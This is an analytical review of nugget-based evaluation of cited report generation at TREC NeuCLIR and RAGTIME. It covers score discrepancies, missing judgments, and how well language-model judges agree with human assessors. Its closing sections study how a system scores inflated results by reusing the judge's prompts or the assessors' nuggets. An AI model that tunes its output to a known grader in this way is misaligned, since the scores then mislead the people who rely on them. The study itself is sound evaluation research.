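*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) derives the general relation between the two formulas for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Each category has its own precision and recall, as each topic does here, so the same arithmetic applies. The F1 of the averages is never lower than the average of the F1s, and the gap can approach 0.5. The choice of formula can also change which system ranks higher. In 1,000 simulated tasks with random guessing, the correlation between the two formulas was only 0.72. Opitz and Burst recommend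 averaging the F1s, or at least stating which formula was used. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) still finds both formulas in the literature under the name "macro F1".

RAGTIME computes its measures for each topic and then averages them, as TREC's question answering track did. Averaging evens out much of the noise in individual judgments. In 2004, that track received 13 pairs of runs with identical answers to the open-ended questions about a subject. Assessors sometimes scored the same answer differently, and in one pair they did so on as many as 12 of the 64 questions. But the average scores of paired runs never differed by more than 0.012.

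Differences between topics are a larger source of error. With the 50 questions of 2003, two runs had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that one was better, and few runs were that far apart. That threshold applies only to the 2003 measure, but RAGTIME's human scores cover only 34 requests, so small differences in its F1 scores also deserve caution.

### The gap in RAGTIME's human F1

By human scoring, the RAGTIME run with the highest F1 was the organizers' baseline, with an average coverage of 0.227 and an average support of 0.550. The harmonic mean of those averages is 0.32, but the reported F1 is 0.145. Computing F1 for each topic and then averaging should give a somewhat lower figure, but in Auto-ARGUE's scores for the same run, it lowers F1 only from 0.61 to 0.56.

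The reported value is also lower than both averages. This is impossible on a single topic, because a harmonic mean is never below the smaller of its two numbers. It could happen over many topics if coverage were often well above support, but that should be rare because unsupported sentences earn no nuggets. Yet all 47 multilingual runs have a human F1 below both averages.

Lawrie and colleagues do not explain the gap. The calculation appears to have left out the 2 in the F1 formula. Doubling 0.145 gives 0.29, which is 90% of 0.32, close to the 93% in Auto-ARGUE's scores. The shortfall is also similar across systems. In the 44 highest-ranked multilingual runs, the reported F1 is between 40% and 47% of the harmonic mean of the averages. The F1 column may instead rest on different judgments from the other two, since only its heading mentions verdicts filled in by a language model, but that would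 be unlikely to reduce the scores of so many systems by nearly the same proportion.

If a missing factor of 2 is the cause, the human F1 scores are about half their true size. The ranking by F1 would still be valid because every run's score was halved, but comparing the human scores directly with Auto-ARGUE's would make the program's scoring look more lenient than it was. The "almost-human-scores" files that NIST's *Runs* page lists for each submission may show whether this happened.

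## Results with human assessors at TREC

NIST's assessors judged that the best-supported runs at NeuCLIR and RAGTIME had sound citations for well over half of their sentences, but no run in either evaluation covered more than about a third of the nuggets.

### The NeuCLIR 2024 pilot

Systems in the pilot received an English request and wrote an English report that cited news articles in one other language. The collections cover 2016 to 2021 and hold about three million articles in Chinese, two million in Persian and five million in Russian. Lawrie and colleagues also ran a search service, so a team could take part without building its own cross-language search engine.

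Four teams entered, from Johns Hopkins University, the University of Waterloo, the University of Amsterdam and the IDA Center for Computing Sciences. They submitted 51 runs, 17 for each language. Assessors judged 21 requests in Chinese, 20 in Persian and 21 in Russian, and Lawrie and colleagues reported five scores for every run:

| Score | What it measures | Best in Chinese | Best in Persian | Best in Russian |
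|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGUE score | rewarded sentences out of rewarded and penalized ones | 0.726 | 0.872 | 0.808 |
| Sentence support | sentences that the cited documents support | 0.840 | 0.919 | 0.874 |
| Citation precision | citations that point to a relevant document | 0.927 | 0.945 | 0.927 |
| Nugget recall | nugget questions that the report answers | 0.327 | 0.303 | 0.339 |
| Nugget support | nuggets in the report whose sentence has support | 0.298 | 0.328 | 0.420 |

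The overview's text gives the top citation precision as about 0.3, which conflicts with the tables, where the lowest score of any run is 0.389.

Nugget support is hard to interpret because its denominator is unclear. The best Persian run had support for 92% of its sentences, so nearly all the nuggets it reported should have had support too, but its nugget support was 0.311. The denominator can't be the whole nugget list either, because several runs scored higher on nugget support than on nugget recall. It is safer to ignore this column.

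That Persian run came from Johns Hopkins and had an ARGUE score of 0.872, sentence support of 0.919 and nugget recall of 0.303. Its reports were mostly well supported but left out most of the information the assessors wanted. Each request had about 14 questions, and a typical report from this system, the best one, answered about four of them, or three if the score left out the questions that had no answer in Persian.

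Unanswerable questions may also explain why 13 of the 17 systems had higher recall in Russian than in Persian. The Persian requests had more questions without an answer in the collection, which would lower Persian recall if those questions stayed in the denominator. The Russian collection is more than twice as large as the Persian one, which could also explain the difference.

### How recall would change the NeuCLIR ranking

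The tables rank runs by ARGUE score, a form of precision that does not account for recall. A one-sentence Chinese report that correctly answered one nugget question would have an ARGUE score of 1.0 but a recall of about 0.07.

The table below shows how eight of the 17 Chinese runs would rank on nugget recall and on F1, with ranks in parentheses. F1 here combines a run's average sentence support and average nugget recall, the two measures that RAGTIME combined a year later.

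| Run | ARGUE score | Nugget recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, GPT-4o | 0.726 (1) | 0.327 (1) | 0.471 (1) |
| IDA, hybrid | 0.637 (2) | 0.236 (6, tied) | 0.365 (3) |
| Johns Hopkins, GPT-3.5 | 0.587 (3) | 0.250 (4) | 0.371 (2) |
| Johns Hopkins, Claude | 0.528 (4) | 0.177 (12) | 0.279 (11) |
| Amsterdam, Llama 70B | 0.464 (6) | 0.181 (11) | 0.275 (12) |
| Waterloo, "crp" | 0.432 (8) | 0.261 (2) | 0.355 (4) |
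| Waterloo, GPT-4o | 0.348 (11) | 0.246 (5) | 0.348 (5) |
| Waterloo, "l70bph" | 0.346 (12) | 0.260 (3) | 0.315 (7) |

Adding recall would not change the winner, because the Johns Hopkins GPT-4o run had the highest ARGUE score, sentence support and nugget recall in all three languages. The order below it would change a great deal. The Claude run falls from fourth to eleventh on F1, and Waterloo's GPT-4o run rises from eleventh to fifth. Similarly, in Persian, Waterloo's "crp" run rises from ninth by ARGUE score to second by recall, and the Johns Hopkins GPT-3.5 run falls from third to ninth.

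These recall ranks are uncertain. In Chinese, second and eighth place on recall are only 0.031 apart, about the same as the standard error of the "crp" run's average recall (0.030, from a standard deviation of 0.138 across 21 requests). ARGUE scores differ more between runs, so they separate the systems better, but only on precision. The NeuCLIR results are good evidence about which system was best, but only weak evidence about the order of the systems in the middle.

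Two Amsterdam runs labelled "postcite" had the lowest nugget recall and citation precision in every language. The label suggests the system wrote its text first and looked for sources afterwards. If so, the result agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that citations added after the text is written rarely support the sentence.

### RAGTIME 2025

RAGTIME put its four languages into one task, so a single report could cite articles in all of them. Teams that did not want to handle other languages could enter an English-only version. Human assessors graded only the short reports, limited to 2,000 characters, because Lawrie and colleagues judged that grading the long ones by hand would cost too much. Auto-ARGUE scored the long reports against the assessors' nuggets.

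Assessors completed 34 of the 61 requests. Lawrie and colleagues count thirteen teams, including themselves and three groups from Johns Hopkins, where four of the six organizers work. Of the 61 report runs, 14 were English-only and 47 were multilingual. The three Johns Hopkins groups submitted 29 of the multilingual runs. As a result, much of the ranking compares variants of a few related systems.

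No run was best on both measures:

| Run | Team | Nugget coverage | Sentence support | Rank by F1, of 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| extractive_rag | organizers | 0.227 | 0.550 | 1 |
| genaius-cluster | GenAIus | 0.218 | 0.521 | 2 |
| cru-ablR-PlaidX- | Johns Hopkins | 0.178 | 0.643 | 3 |
| las_ag_round_robin | NC State University | 0.232 | 0.312 | 11 |
| v1_qwen | Central South University | 0.005 | 0.038 | 47 |

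Lawrie and colleagues give 0.227 as the highest nugget coverage, but their table lists 0.232 for the NC State run. With 16 nuggets per request, either figure means fewer than four nuggets per report. The NC State run found slightly more nuggets than any other system, but its citations supported less than a third of its sentences.

The run with the highest sentence support appears to come from Crucible, Dietz and colleagues' system, since NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings* (2025) describes a closely related run as a version of Crucible. A third of the run's sentences failed, but RAGTIME's strict rule for sentences with several citations can't explain why, because reports from the group that submitted the run averaged almost exactly one citation per sentence.

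Auto-ARGUE scored several runs above 0.9 on sentence support, but no run exceeded 0.643 when human assessors did the scoring. The human scores therefore don't support Lawrie and colleagues' conclusion that citation accuracy is close to solved for systems that include reasonable checks. The conclusion may still be correct, because missing judgments probably lowered the human scores.

The best English-only run, from the WueRAG team, had coverage of 0.152 and support of 0.530, which would put it around the middle of the multilingual runs. Most of the other English-only runs came from Democritus University of Thrace, and none of those covered more than 0.024 of the nuggets. Every multilingual team cited English articles more than those in any other language, and English articles received nearly half of the citations in the organizers' run.

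### The extractive baseline

The organizers' baseline, which had the best human F1, is simple. According to NIST, it generates ten search queries, takes the top three documents for each, extracts facts from them and groups the facts to remove duplicates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model with public weights, extracts and groups the facts. The output is a series of independent facts, as in a bulleted list. The organizers had tuned the prompts on the NeuCLIR pilot, which RAGTIME gave every team as development data.

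The baseline did well partly because short single-fact sentences are the easiest to support, and a list of facts scores the same as a well-organized essay with the same facts and citations. But its content was also strong, with the second-highest nugget coverage of all the runs.

The baseline's reports averaged 1,319 characters under both length limits, which is about two-thirds of the length allowed for a short report and an eighth of that allowed for a long one. NC State's short reports averaged 2,947 characters, and the organizers cut everything after the first 2,000 before scoring.

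### The missing support judgments

Assessors made only 17,071 of the 25,032 support judgments that RAGTIME needed, because of an error in distributing the work. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied the other 7,961, or 32% of the total. The missing human judgments affect nugget coverage as well as sentence support, since an unsupported sentence gets no credit for nuggets.

Lawrie and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 pairs that human assessors had already judged, chosen to balance the verdicts. It reached a precision of 0.815 and a recall of 0.814. They say this is similar to the agreement they found when they checked a small sample of the assessors' verdicts themselves, so some of the disagreement may come from the assessors.

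They also computed an optimistic version of every score, which treats every missing pair as supported, and a pessimistic version, which treats every missing pair as unsupported. If the missing pairs were spread evenly, a run with one citation per sentence would score 0.32 higher on sentence support in the optimistic version than in the pessimistic one. That gap is larger than the difference between first and 34th place among the multilingual runs.

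This table gives the Kendall's tau between each version's ranking and the published one:

| Assumption about missing pairs | Sentence support | Nugget coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all supported | 0.482 | 0.818 | 0.770 |
| all unsupported | 0.905 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

A tau of 0.482 means the two rankings order roughly a quarter of all pairs of runs differently. The sentence support ranking therefore depends heavily on the missing verdicts. The coverage ranking changes less, with about 9% of pairs switching order even in the optimistic version. One reason may be that a report can state the same nugget in several sentences, so a single verdict is less likely to decide whether the nugget counts.

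The published scores are almost the same as the pessimistic ones. Lawrie and colleagues infer that GPT-5 Mini was very strict, but this doesn't fit their own test, where the model had a precision and recall of about 0.81 on a balanced sample and so must have accepted about half of the pairs. If it had accepted about half of the 7,961 missing pairs, the published coverage ranking would differ noticeably from the pessimistic one. Perhaps the missing pairs came mostly from runs with poor citations, or perhaps some of the model's verdicts were left out of the final scores. Other researchers can check, because NIST's *2025 RAGTIME Track* (2025) provides the citation and nugget annotations for each run.

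For now, the human scores for sentence support and nugget coverage are best treated as close to the lowest values the data allow. The optimistic version of the nugget coverage score, however, can rise only where an unjudged sentence contains a nugget.

### Why recall stays low

The scoring rule is part of the explanation, because a report gets no credit for a nugget if the citations don't support the sentence containing it. The baseline's sentence support was 0.550. If sentences with nuggets were supported at the same rate, and each nugget appeared once, the reports mentioned about 0.227/0.550 = 41% of the nuggets. So a typical report probably mentioned six or seven of the 16 nuggets and got credit for fewer than four. Some of the lost credit may be due to missing judgments.

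RAGTIME's lists are also hard for any one system to cover because their facts came from a pool of documents that the various systems cited or ranked highly. Lawrie and colleagues compared the citations of every pair of runs and found clear clusters within teams, so different teams were finding partly different documents, and the assessors drew on all of them.

Length matters too, since Auto-ARGUE scored systems as covering more nuggets in the long reports. But the baseline had nearly the highest coverage while using only two-thirds of the short limit, so lack of space can't be the main problem for every system.

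The other candidate is search, because a system can't report a fact it never found. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much search quality matters by combining 15 search systems with four report-writing programs on 19 requests from NeuCLIR. Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote all the reports, and each program could process 50 documents. Auto-ARGUE scored the coverage, not human assessors.

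The search results were scored with α-nDCG, which rewards a list of documents for containing nuggets. Documents near the top count for more, and a nugget counts for less if an earlier document already contained it. The table shows how closely this score correlated with the nugget coverage of the finished reports, first for individual requests and then for each search system's average over all requests.

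| Program | How it searches | Individual requests | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher, one query | searches once | 0.559 | 0.811 |
| GPT Researcher, three queries | adds two queries of its own | 0.349 | 0.489 |
| Bullet List | writes ten queries of its own | 0.265 | 0.463 |
| LangGraph | searches again to fill gaps it notices | 0.334 | 0.289 |

Better search was associated with better coverage, most clearly in the simplest program. Samuel and colleagues think the more complex programs can partly make up for a weak search system by adapting their queries to it. The averages cover only 15 search systems. With 15 points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to differ from zero at the 5% significance level, and only the simplest program's correlation does.

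Samuel and colleagues also scored the same search results by ordinary relevance, which ignores nuggets. For individual requests, these scores correlated weakly with coverage, at 0.141 for the simplest program and close to zero for the other three. Ten relevant articles that repeat the same two facts add little to a report, which helps explain how NeuCLIR runs could have a citation precision above 0.9 and a nugget recall below 0.3.

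RAGTIME's human scores suggest the same thing. Judging by their names, six runs from one Johns Hopkins group seem to use the same writing program with different search systems, which the group also entered in RAGTIME's search task. Their human nugget coverage ranged from 0.152 to 0.192. The run using the search system with the best relevance score had a coverage of 0.173, and the run with the highest coverage used the fourth-best search system. Six runs are too few to prove much, but they give no sign that better relevance ranking raised coverage.

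Search does not account for most of the missing nuggets, however. In Samuel and colleagues' data, the weakest search system's top 20 documents contained 55% of the nuggets, and those of the system that found the most contained 87%. Here is the nugget coverage of the reports that each program wrote with these two search systems:

| Program | With the weakest search (55%) | With the fullest search (87%) | Gain |
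|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher, one query | 0.449 | 0.568 | 0.119 |
| GPT Researcher, three queries | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.020 |
| Bullet List | 0.570 | 0.599 | 0.029 |
| LangGraph | 0.490 | 0.569 | 0.079 |

Nugget coverage rose by 32 percentage points in the documents but by only 2 to 12 points in the reports. Even with the fullest search, the reports left out at least 40% of the nuggets, and Auto-ARGUE gives higher coverage scores than the assessors did. The comparison is rough because most of the programs also wrote their own queries, so they didn't work from exactly those 20 documents.

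*DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) reports how many vital nuggets a system lost at each step in another TREC track. During development, the system's documents contained 98% of the vital nuggets, the passages it selected from them contained 71%, and the finished answers fully covered 36%. A version with access to the correct nuggets reached 48%. The RAG track has its own questions and scoring, and these figures come from one system, so they show only that a system can find nearly all the vital nuggets and still fail to fully cover most of them. Low coverage was not unusual in that track. According to *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), the median run fully covered 49% of the vital nuggets in a hand-written set, with a model doing the matching.

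Samuel and colleagues also tried a task in which a system writes articles from videos. There, better search was instead associated with lower coverage (a correlation of -0.58), though also with higher factual accuracy. They suspect that the model relied on what it had learned in training, because the events were prominent news between 2015 and 2023. The evaluator in that experiment credited a fact whether or not the citation supported it, so a system could score well on coverage without retrieving anything relevant. ARGUE prevents this by crediting a nugget only when a citation supports it.

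### RAGTIME 2026

RAGTIME ran again in 2026. NIST's *Call for Participation* (2026) set a deadline for runs in the second half of July and scheduled the conference for 16 to 20 November. No scores from the track appear to be public as of early December 2026.

Lawrie and colleagues announced that Spanish would replace Arabic in the document collection, the English-only task would end, and a new task called autonuggetization would be added. A system in this task receives a report request and the collection, and returns a fixed number of one-sentence questions that a good report should answer. Assessors match the questions to the nuggets they wrote for the main task, and the system's score depends on how many nuggets are matched.

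The new task separates two causes of low coverage that the 2025 scores combine. A system may fail to identify what the reader wants, or it may identify this but fail to find, include or correctly cite the facts. If systems write good questions and their reports still cover few nuggets, the problem lies in the later steps. Because the language is different, a change in coverage scores from 2025 to 2026 will not by itself show whether systems have improved.

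## Language models as assessors

Human assessment is the expensive part of this method, and RAGTIME's assessors finished only 34 of the 61 requests. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running a large campaign such as TREC in the tens of thousands of dollars. Researchers have therefore tried to use language models as assessors, first to judge reports against nuggets that people wrote, and then to write the nuggets too.

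### How Auto-ARGUE scores a report

Auto-ARGUE, Walden and colleagues' program, follows ARGUE's decision tree for every sentence. It looks up the answers it can and sends the remaining questions to a judge model, which answers yes or no. Each prompt includes a few worked examples. The prompt on whether a document supports a sentence has eight, according to Farzi and colleagues.

Sentence 7 of the film report, on the new scenes after the end credits, would go through these steps:

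1. The program finds that the sentence has a citation, to document D14.
2. It looks up D14 in the nugget list. The document attests an answer to the question of what the studio did to *Endgame*, so it counts as relevant. The judge model can make this decision instead if necessary.
3. The judge model reads the document and the sentence, and decides whether the one supports the other.
4. The judge model decides which nugget questions the sentence answers correctly.
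5. After the last sentence, the program collects the answers from the whole report and works out which OR and AND nuggets the report has earned.
6. The program computes sentence support, nugget recall (plain and weighted) and F1.

For a sentence without a citation, the judge model decides whether it needs one and whether the report has already made the claim.

Walden and colleagues also released a web app, ARGUE-viz, that displays the verdicts for each sentence. Anyone who doubts a score can read the sentences and see which nuggets the program credited to each.

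### Agreement with people on NeuCLIR

Walden and colleagues tested the program on the 51 runs of the NeuCLIR pilot, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The nuggets and relevance labels came from NIST's assessors, so the test covered only the model's decisions. The researchers ranked the runs in each language by the program's scores and by the assessors' scores, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. They also used the Wilcoxon test, which checks whether one run's scores are reliably higher than another's across requests, and counted how often the two sets of scores led to the same verdict on a pair of runs.

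Walden and colleagues found good agreement on nugget recall and better agreement on sentence support. In a later version of the paper, they added two tasks from TREC's 2024 RAG track, in which systems write cited answers to questions, and again found good correlations between the rankings.

*DoGMaTiQ* reports that Walden and colleagues found a tau of 0.73 for recall on NeuCLIR, but that repeating their experiment gave 0.63. The paper attributes the difference, based on discussion with them, to randomness in the model's output and to stricter, revised versions of Auto-ARGUE. The two rankings order about 13% of pairs of runs differently at a tau of 0.73 and about 18% at 0.63. Researchers therefore have to measure agreement again whenever they change the version of Auto-ARGUE or the judge model.

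### The test on RAGTIME's short reports

RAGTIME made a larger test possible because Lawrie and colleagues had both human and automatic scores for the short reports. Auto-ARGUE used the assessors' nuggets, with a Llama 3 model of 70 billion parameters as the judge. The table gives three measures of agreement:

| Score | Kendall's tau between rankings of runs | Gap-aware tau | Pearson correlation on single requests |
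|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence support | 0.663 | 0.521 | 0.440 |
| Nugget coverage | 0.549 | 0.417 | 0.604 |
| F1 | 0.622 | 0.496 | 0.607 |

The program's ranking of the runs and the assessors' ranking have a tau of 0.622, so they disagree about the order of roughly one pair of runs in five. Lawrie and colleagues call this agreement strong, but it is well below 0.8, the value that researchers usually consider good.

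The gap-aware version of tau penalizes a swap less when the two runs have nearly the same score, and it gives more weight to the top of the ranking. Its values are lower than those of ordinary tau for all three scores, so many disagreements concern runs with clearly different scores or runs near the top. If most disagreements were between near-ties, the gap-aware values would be higher.

The last column gives the linear correlation between the two sets of scores, where each point is one run's report on one request. For support, the correlation is only 0.44, so Auto-ARGUE's score for a single report is a weak predictor of an assessor's score.

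The scores for six of the runs show the disagreement more concretely:

| Run | Coverage: program / people | Support: program / people | Rank by F1: program / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| extractive_rag (organizers) | 0.498 / 0.227 | 0.771 / 0.550 | 2 / 1 |
| genaius-cluster | 0.393 / 0.218 | 0.764 / 0.521 | 21 / 2 |
| cru-ablR-PlaidX- (Johns Hopkins) | 0.347 / 0.178 | 0.934 / 0.643 | 25 / 3 |
| lg_nt_4q12r3l_mt_c (Johns Hopkins) | 0.461 / 0.201 | 0.902 / 0.487 | 1 / 5 |
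| las_ag_round_robin (NC State) | 0.426 / 0.232 | 0.732 / 0.312 | 16 / 11 |
| v1_qwen (Central South University) | 0.223 / 0.005 | 0.004 / 0.038 | 46 / 47 |

The program ranks the organizers' baseline near the top and the weakest run at the bottom, as the assessors do. But it ranks the assessors' second and third choices 21st and 25th. Its F1 scores are close together, from 0.562 for second place to 0.481 for 25th, so small errors move a run many places.

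### Why the program's scores are higher

Auto-ARGUE gave every multilingual run it scored higher nugget coverage than the assessors did. The baseline's coverage was 0.227 when scored by the assessors and 0.498 when scored by Auto-ARGUE. One cause is that RAGTIME's assessors credited a nugget only if the sentence containing it had support. Auto-ARGUE evidently does not require this, because it credited the v1_qwen run with 22% of the nuggets while finding support for only 0.4% of the run's sentences.

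Dividing human coverage by human support gives an estimate of the share of nuggets a report mentions, with or without support. For the baseline, the estimate is 0.41, much closer to the program's 0.498 than the human coverage score is. For GenAIus's cluster run it is 0.42, against the program's 0.39, and for the AMU1ML run both figures are 0.36. The estimate for the NC State run is an implausible 0.74. Still, the method suggests that the gap between human and program coverage comes mostly from the program not requiring support, and less from a judge model that matches nuggets too generously.

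The assessors' coverage ranking correlates better with Auto-ARGUE's F1 ranking (0.704) than with its coverage ranking (0.549), probably because F1 accounts for support and Auto-ARGUE's coverage does not. To make Auto-ARGUE's coverage measure the same thing as RAGTIME's, an evaluator should count only the nuggets in sentences that passed the support check.

The gap in support, where Lawrie and colleagues found the assessors "stingier" than the program, has a different explanation. Some of it may come from the missing human judgments, which probably lowered the human scores, and some from a lenient judge model. The data aren't enough to separate the two effects.

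Only Auto-ARGUE scored RAGTIME's long reports. The tau between its rankings of the same runs on short and long reports was 0.849 for support, 0.583 for coverage and 0.600 for F1. The last two are about as low as its agreement with the assessors on the short reports. Lawrie and colleagues suggest that noise in the program could explain the difference between the short and long rankings. If so, nobody can tell from these scores whether some systems are really better at long reports than at short ones.

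### How a high tau can mislead

Tau over all runs includes many pairs that are easy to order. Suppose that ten of twenty systems are good and ten are poor, and that a judge separates the two groups correctly but orders the systems within each at random. Of the 190 pairs, 100 consist of one good and one poor system, and the judge orders all of those correctly. It orders about half of the other 90 correctly, so these roughly cancel out. Its tau is about 100/190 = 0.53, although its order of the good systems is random. A judge that correctly sorts the twenty systems into five groups of four, and orders them at random within each group, would have a tau of about 0.84.

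*DoGMaTiQ* recounts an analysis by Clarke and Dietz of a comparison of 75 systems, in which automatic and manual assessment had a tau of 0.89. They removed the lowest-ranked systems step by step, and among the top 20 the tau was only 0.51. Automatic assessment disagreed with people on the order of about 5% of all pairs of systems, but about 25% of pairs among the top 20. The top systems matter most to researchers, who use evaluations to find out whether a new system improves on the best existing ones.

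A judge can also get a high tau without measuring most of what the evaluation covers. The Rag4Reports challenge, which reused RAGTIME's data, ranked automatic judges by how well they reproduced a reference ranking of RAGTIME's runs. Auto-ARGUE's F1 had a tau of 0.636. The best entry, by Tran and colleagues, had 0.559. It used the simple check of each sentence against its first citation, with a small model trained to recognize entailment and no nuggets. On single requests, however, its correlation with the reference was only 0.168, compared with 0.607 for Auto-ARGUE. Runs with careful citations tended to be good in other ways, so the check ranked runs fairly accurately even though it was a poor measure of any one report.

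The two accounts of the challenge differ on how the reference ranking was produced. Tran and colleagues say human annotators produced it, while Dietz and Yang, in *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, say it came semi-automatically from Auto-ARGUE. The first account fits the numbers better. If the ranking had come from Auto-ARGUE, Auto-ARGUE's agreement with it should be far higher than 0.636. Its correlation of 0.607 on single requests is also the same as its correlation with the human F1 scores in RAGTIME.

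### Writing the nuggets with a model

Auto-ARGUE still needs an assessor to write nuggets for every request. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* avoids this where a dataset already has a list of reference claims, by having a model turn each claim into a question. DoGMaTiQ starts from the documents instead. It is a program that writes ARGUE-style nuggets in these steps:

1. A search system finds documents for the request.
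2. A model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) summarizes each document in its original language, because questions written directly from a document tend to dwell on its minor details.
3. From each summary, the model writes one to six question-and-answer pairs in English. It writes the answer before the question, to make invented answers less likely.
4. The program merges questions that mean the same thing. Comparing 1,000 questions with each other would take 499,500 model calls, so a small model first picks out pairs with similar wording, and a larger one (Llama 3.3 70B) confirms them.
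5. For each merged group, the larger model chooses the best wording, removes implausible answers, and decides whether the nugget is an AND or an OR nugget.
6. A classifier ranks the questions and keeps the top 20. It uses 19 criteria, including clarity, reading level, and how well the question fits the person making the request. Its training examples were human-written nuggets and DoGMaTiQ nuggets that did not match them.

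Two tests used RAGTIME, with 16 requests and 59 runs. In the first, Auto-ARGUE scored every run twice, once with DoGMaTiQ's nuggets and once with the assessors' nuggets. The two rankings had a tau of 0.734. Choosing 20 of the generated questions at random gave 0.591. Choosing the ones that came up in the most documents gave 0.541, which counts against the old idea that the most frequently mentioned facts are the most important. The nugget generator from GINGER, a report-writing system, gave 0.640.

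That test says how well the model replaces the person who writes the nuggets. The second test also replaced the person who matches them, by comparing Auto-ARGUE's rankings with those of the assessors:

| Nuggets used with Auto-ARGUE | NeuCLIR, tau | RAGTIME, tau | RAGTIME, weighted tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| written by assessors | 0.630 | 0.578 | 0.589 |
| DoGMaTiQ | 0.586 | 0.505 | 0.383 |
| 20 random generated questions | 0.552 | 0.372 | 0.291 |

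Even with the assessors' own nuggets, Auto-ARGUE orders about 21% of the pairs of RAGTIME runs differently from the assessors. DoGMaTiQ's nuggets raise this to about 25%. By this measure, most of the disagreement comes from the automatic judging rather than the model-written nuggets. The DoGMaTiQ paper stresses that its nuggets keep 93% of the achievable tau on NeuCLIR and 87% on RAGTIME.

The weighted tau, which gives more weight to the highest-ranked runs, is less encouraging. It falls 35% on RAGTIME, from 0.589 to 0.383. Model-written nuggets seem to distort the ranking most among the best systems, where Clarke and Dietz found automatic assessment to be weakest.

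The researchers also tested whether near-duplicate runs inflate the result by keeping only each team's top-priority run, which left 12. DoGMaTiQ's tau was 0.748, almost the same as over all 59 runs, while GINGER's dropped from 0.640 to 0.545. This is some reassurance, but 12 runs make only 66 pairs, and the priority labels are the teams' own guesses about which runs are strongest. The reference was also Auto-ARGUE with human nuggets, so the test does not measure agreement with assessors.

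### Nuggets from comparing reports

Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026), in *Too Many Questions*, draw nuggets from the reports instead of the documents. They worry that many generated questions are so general that every competent system answers them, so scores bunch together at the top. Their method, PrefNugget, has a model compare pairs of reports on the same request and pick the better one. For each pair, starting with the strongest reports, the model then writes a question that the winner answers much better than the loser, stopping at 20 questions. A grader scores each report from 0 to 5 on every question, and the report's final score can be its average or its highest grade.

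Starting from the strongest reports was always better than starting from random ones. PrefNugget was the best method on some measures in two other TREC tracks. On RAGTIME's nugget coverage, all the methods did about equally well, with a tau of roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

Surprisingly, questions that a model wrote from the request alone, without seeing any reports or documents, were competitive on most measures, and five questions were often enough. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the test requests may be too easy for a modern model, or that they may include model-written material. In either case, a system that can guess the questions has an advantage that may be unrelated to how well it searches the collection.

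Their results also show that a nugget judge reveals little about citations. On RAGTIME, PrefNugget's ranking had a tau of 0.70 with nugget coverage and -0.01 with citation support. Grading the cited documents instead of the reports raised the tau with citation support only to 0.20. Coverage and support therefore need separate judges, just as they needed separate decisions from assessors.

Dietz and colleagues describe the RAGTIME reference rankings as NIST's manual ones, but Farzi and colleagues, whose data they used, say that the RAGTIME scores came from Auto-ARGUE. A tau of 0.70 on that data therefore measures agreement between two programs.

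### When the writer and the judge are alike

An evaluation is circular when the system that writes the report and the judge that grades it share something that lets the system score higher without writing a better report. They may share the underlying model, a prompt, or the nuggets. This can happen unintentionally, for example when a team uses a popular model that is also the judge, or checks its drafts with the judge's published prompt.

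DoGMaTiQ found by accident that a system may score too high when it uses the same model that writes the nuggets for grading it. When Llama replaced Claude as the nugget writer, the tau with rankings from human nuggets fell from 0.734 to 0.319. The Llama questions looked sound, though they were less tailored to the person making the request. However, ten of the RAGTIME runs came from a system that also used Llama to write nuggets, and they scored far higher than their other results would predict. DoGMaTiQ suggests that the same would happen with Claude nuggets if the system ran on Claude.

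*Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Crucible, a system built around nuggets. Before writing, Crucible predicts which questions a good report should answer. It generates questions from the documents it finds, merges duplicates and keeps the best 20, much as DoGMaTiQ does. It then looks for a passage that answers each question and condenses the passage into one sentence. The report is a list of these sentences, each with one citation to the passage's source document.

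Before choosing which sentences go into the report, Crucible can also check each candidate with Auto-ARGUE's own prompts and drop those that fail. The table shows Auto-ARGUE's scores on NeuCLIR's requests:

| System | Nugget recall | Share of sentences with a nugget | Citation support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible without the check | 0.584 | 0.805 | 0.595 |
| Crucible with the check | 0.562 | 0.826 | 0.932 |
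| Bullet-point system from the NeuCLIR pilot | 0.508 | 0.468 | 0.835 |

Even without the check, Crucible covers more nuggets than the bullet-point system, one of the best in the pilot, and has a higher nugget density, so planning a report around questions appears to work. The large increase in citation support is harder to interpret. After reading some of the reports, Dietz and colleagues concluded that most of the original citations had been correct, and that the check favors sentences whose support is stated plainly in the passage. That would help a reader, but they also say the near-perfect score may come from using the judge's own prompts.

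### What a system gains from knowing the evaluation

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz and colleagues used Crucible to study this problem experimentally. They chose 19 NeuCLIR requests because people had written all the nuggets without help from a model. Llama 3.3 70B served as both the writer and Auto-ARGUE's judge. The researchers gave Crucible three kinds of knowledge and compared the results.

The first of the three tests compared systems built for this evaluation with systems built for other tasks. Crucible scored at least 16% higher than GINGER on every measure, and up to 100% higher on some. Both systems plan their reports around nuggets, but GINGER was designed for a different evaluation. This is the weakest of the three tests because the two systems differ in many other ways.

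Crucible filtered its sentences with Auto-ARGUE's prompts. Dropping sentences whose citations failed raised citation support by 18% to 20%, depending on report length. Also requiring the source passage to answer the question raised it by 24% to 33%. The share of sentences containing a nugget rose by 3% to 7%.

Finally, the researchers replaced the nuggets Crucible had predicted with the assessors' actual nuggets. Nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%. When Crucible had both the assessors' nuggets and the prompts, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on nugget recall, nugget density, relevant sentences and citation support.

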